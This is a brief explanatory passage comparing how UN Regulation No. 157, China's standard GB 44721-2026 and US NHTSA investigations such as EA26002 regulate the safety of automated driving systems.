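UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving, requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The strategy could be to slow down, return control to the driver or prevent the system from being activated. China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Digital Trends, the standard sets performance requirements for responses to hazards, covers interaction with the driver and calls for outside organisations to run confirmatory tests.

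The United States relies more on investigating cars already in use and requiring recalls when it finds a defect. In investigation EA26002, NHTSA is asking how many misses and false alarms a safety check has had, five years after Tesla first installed it.
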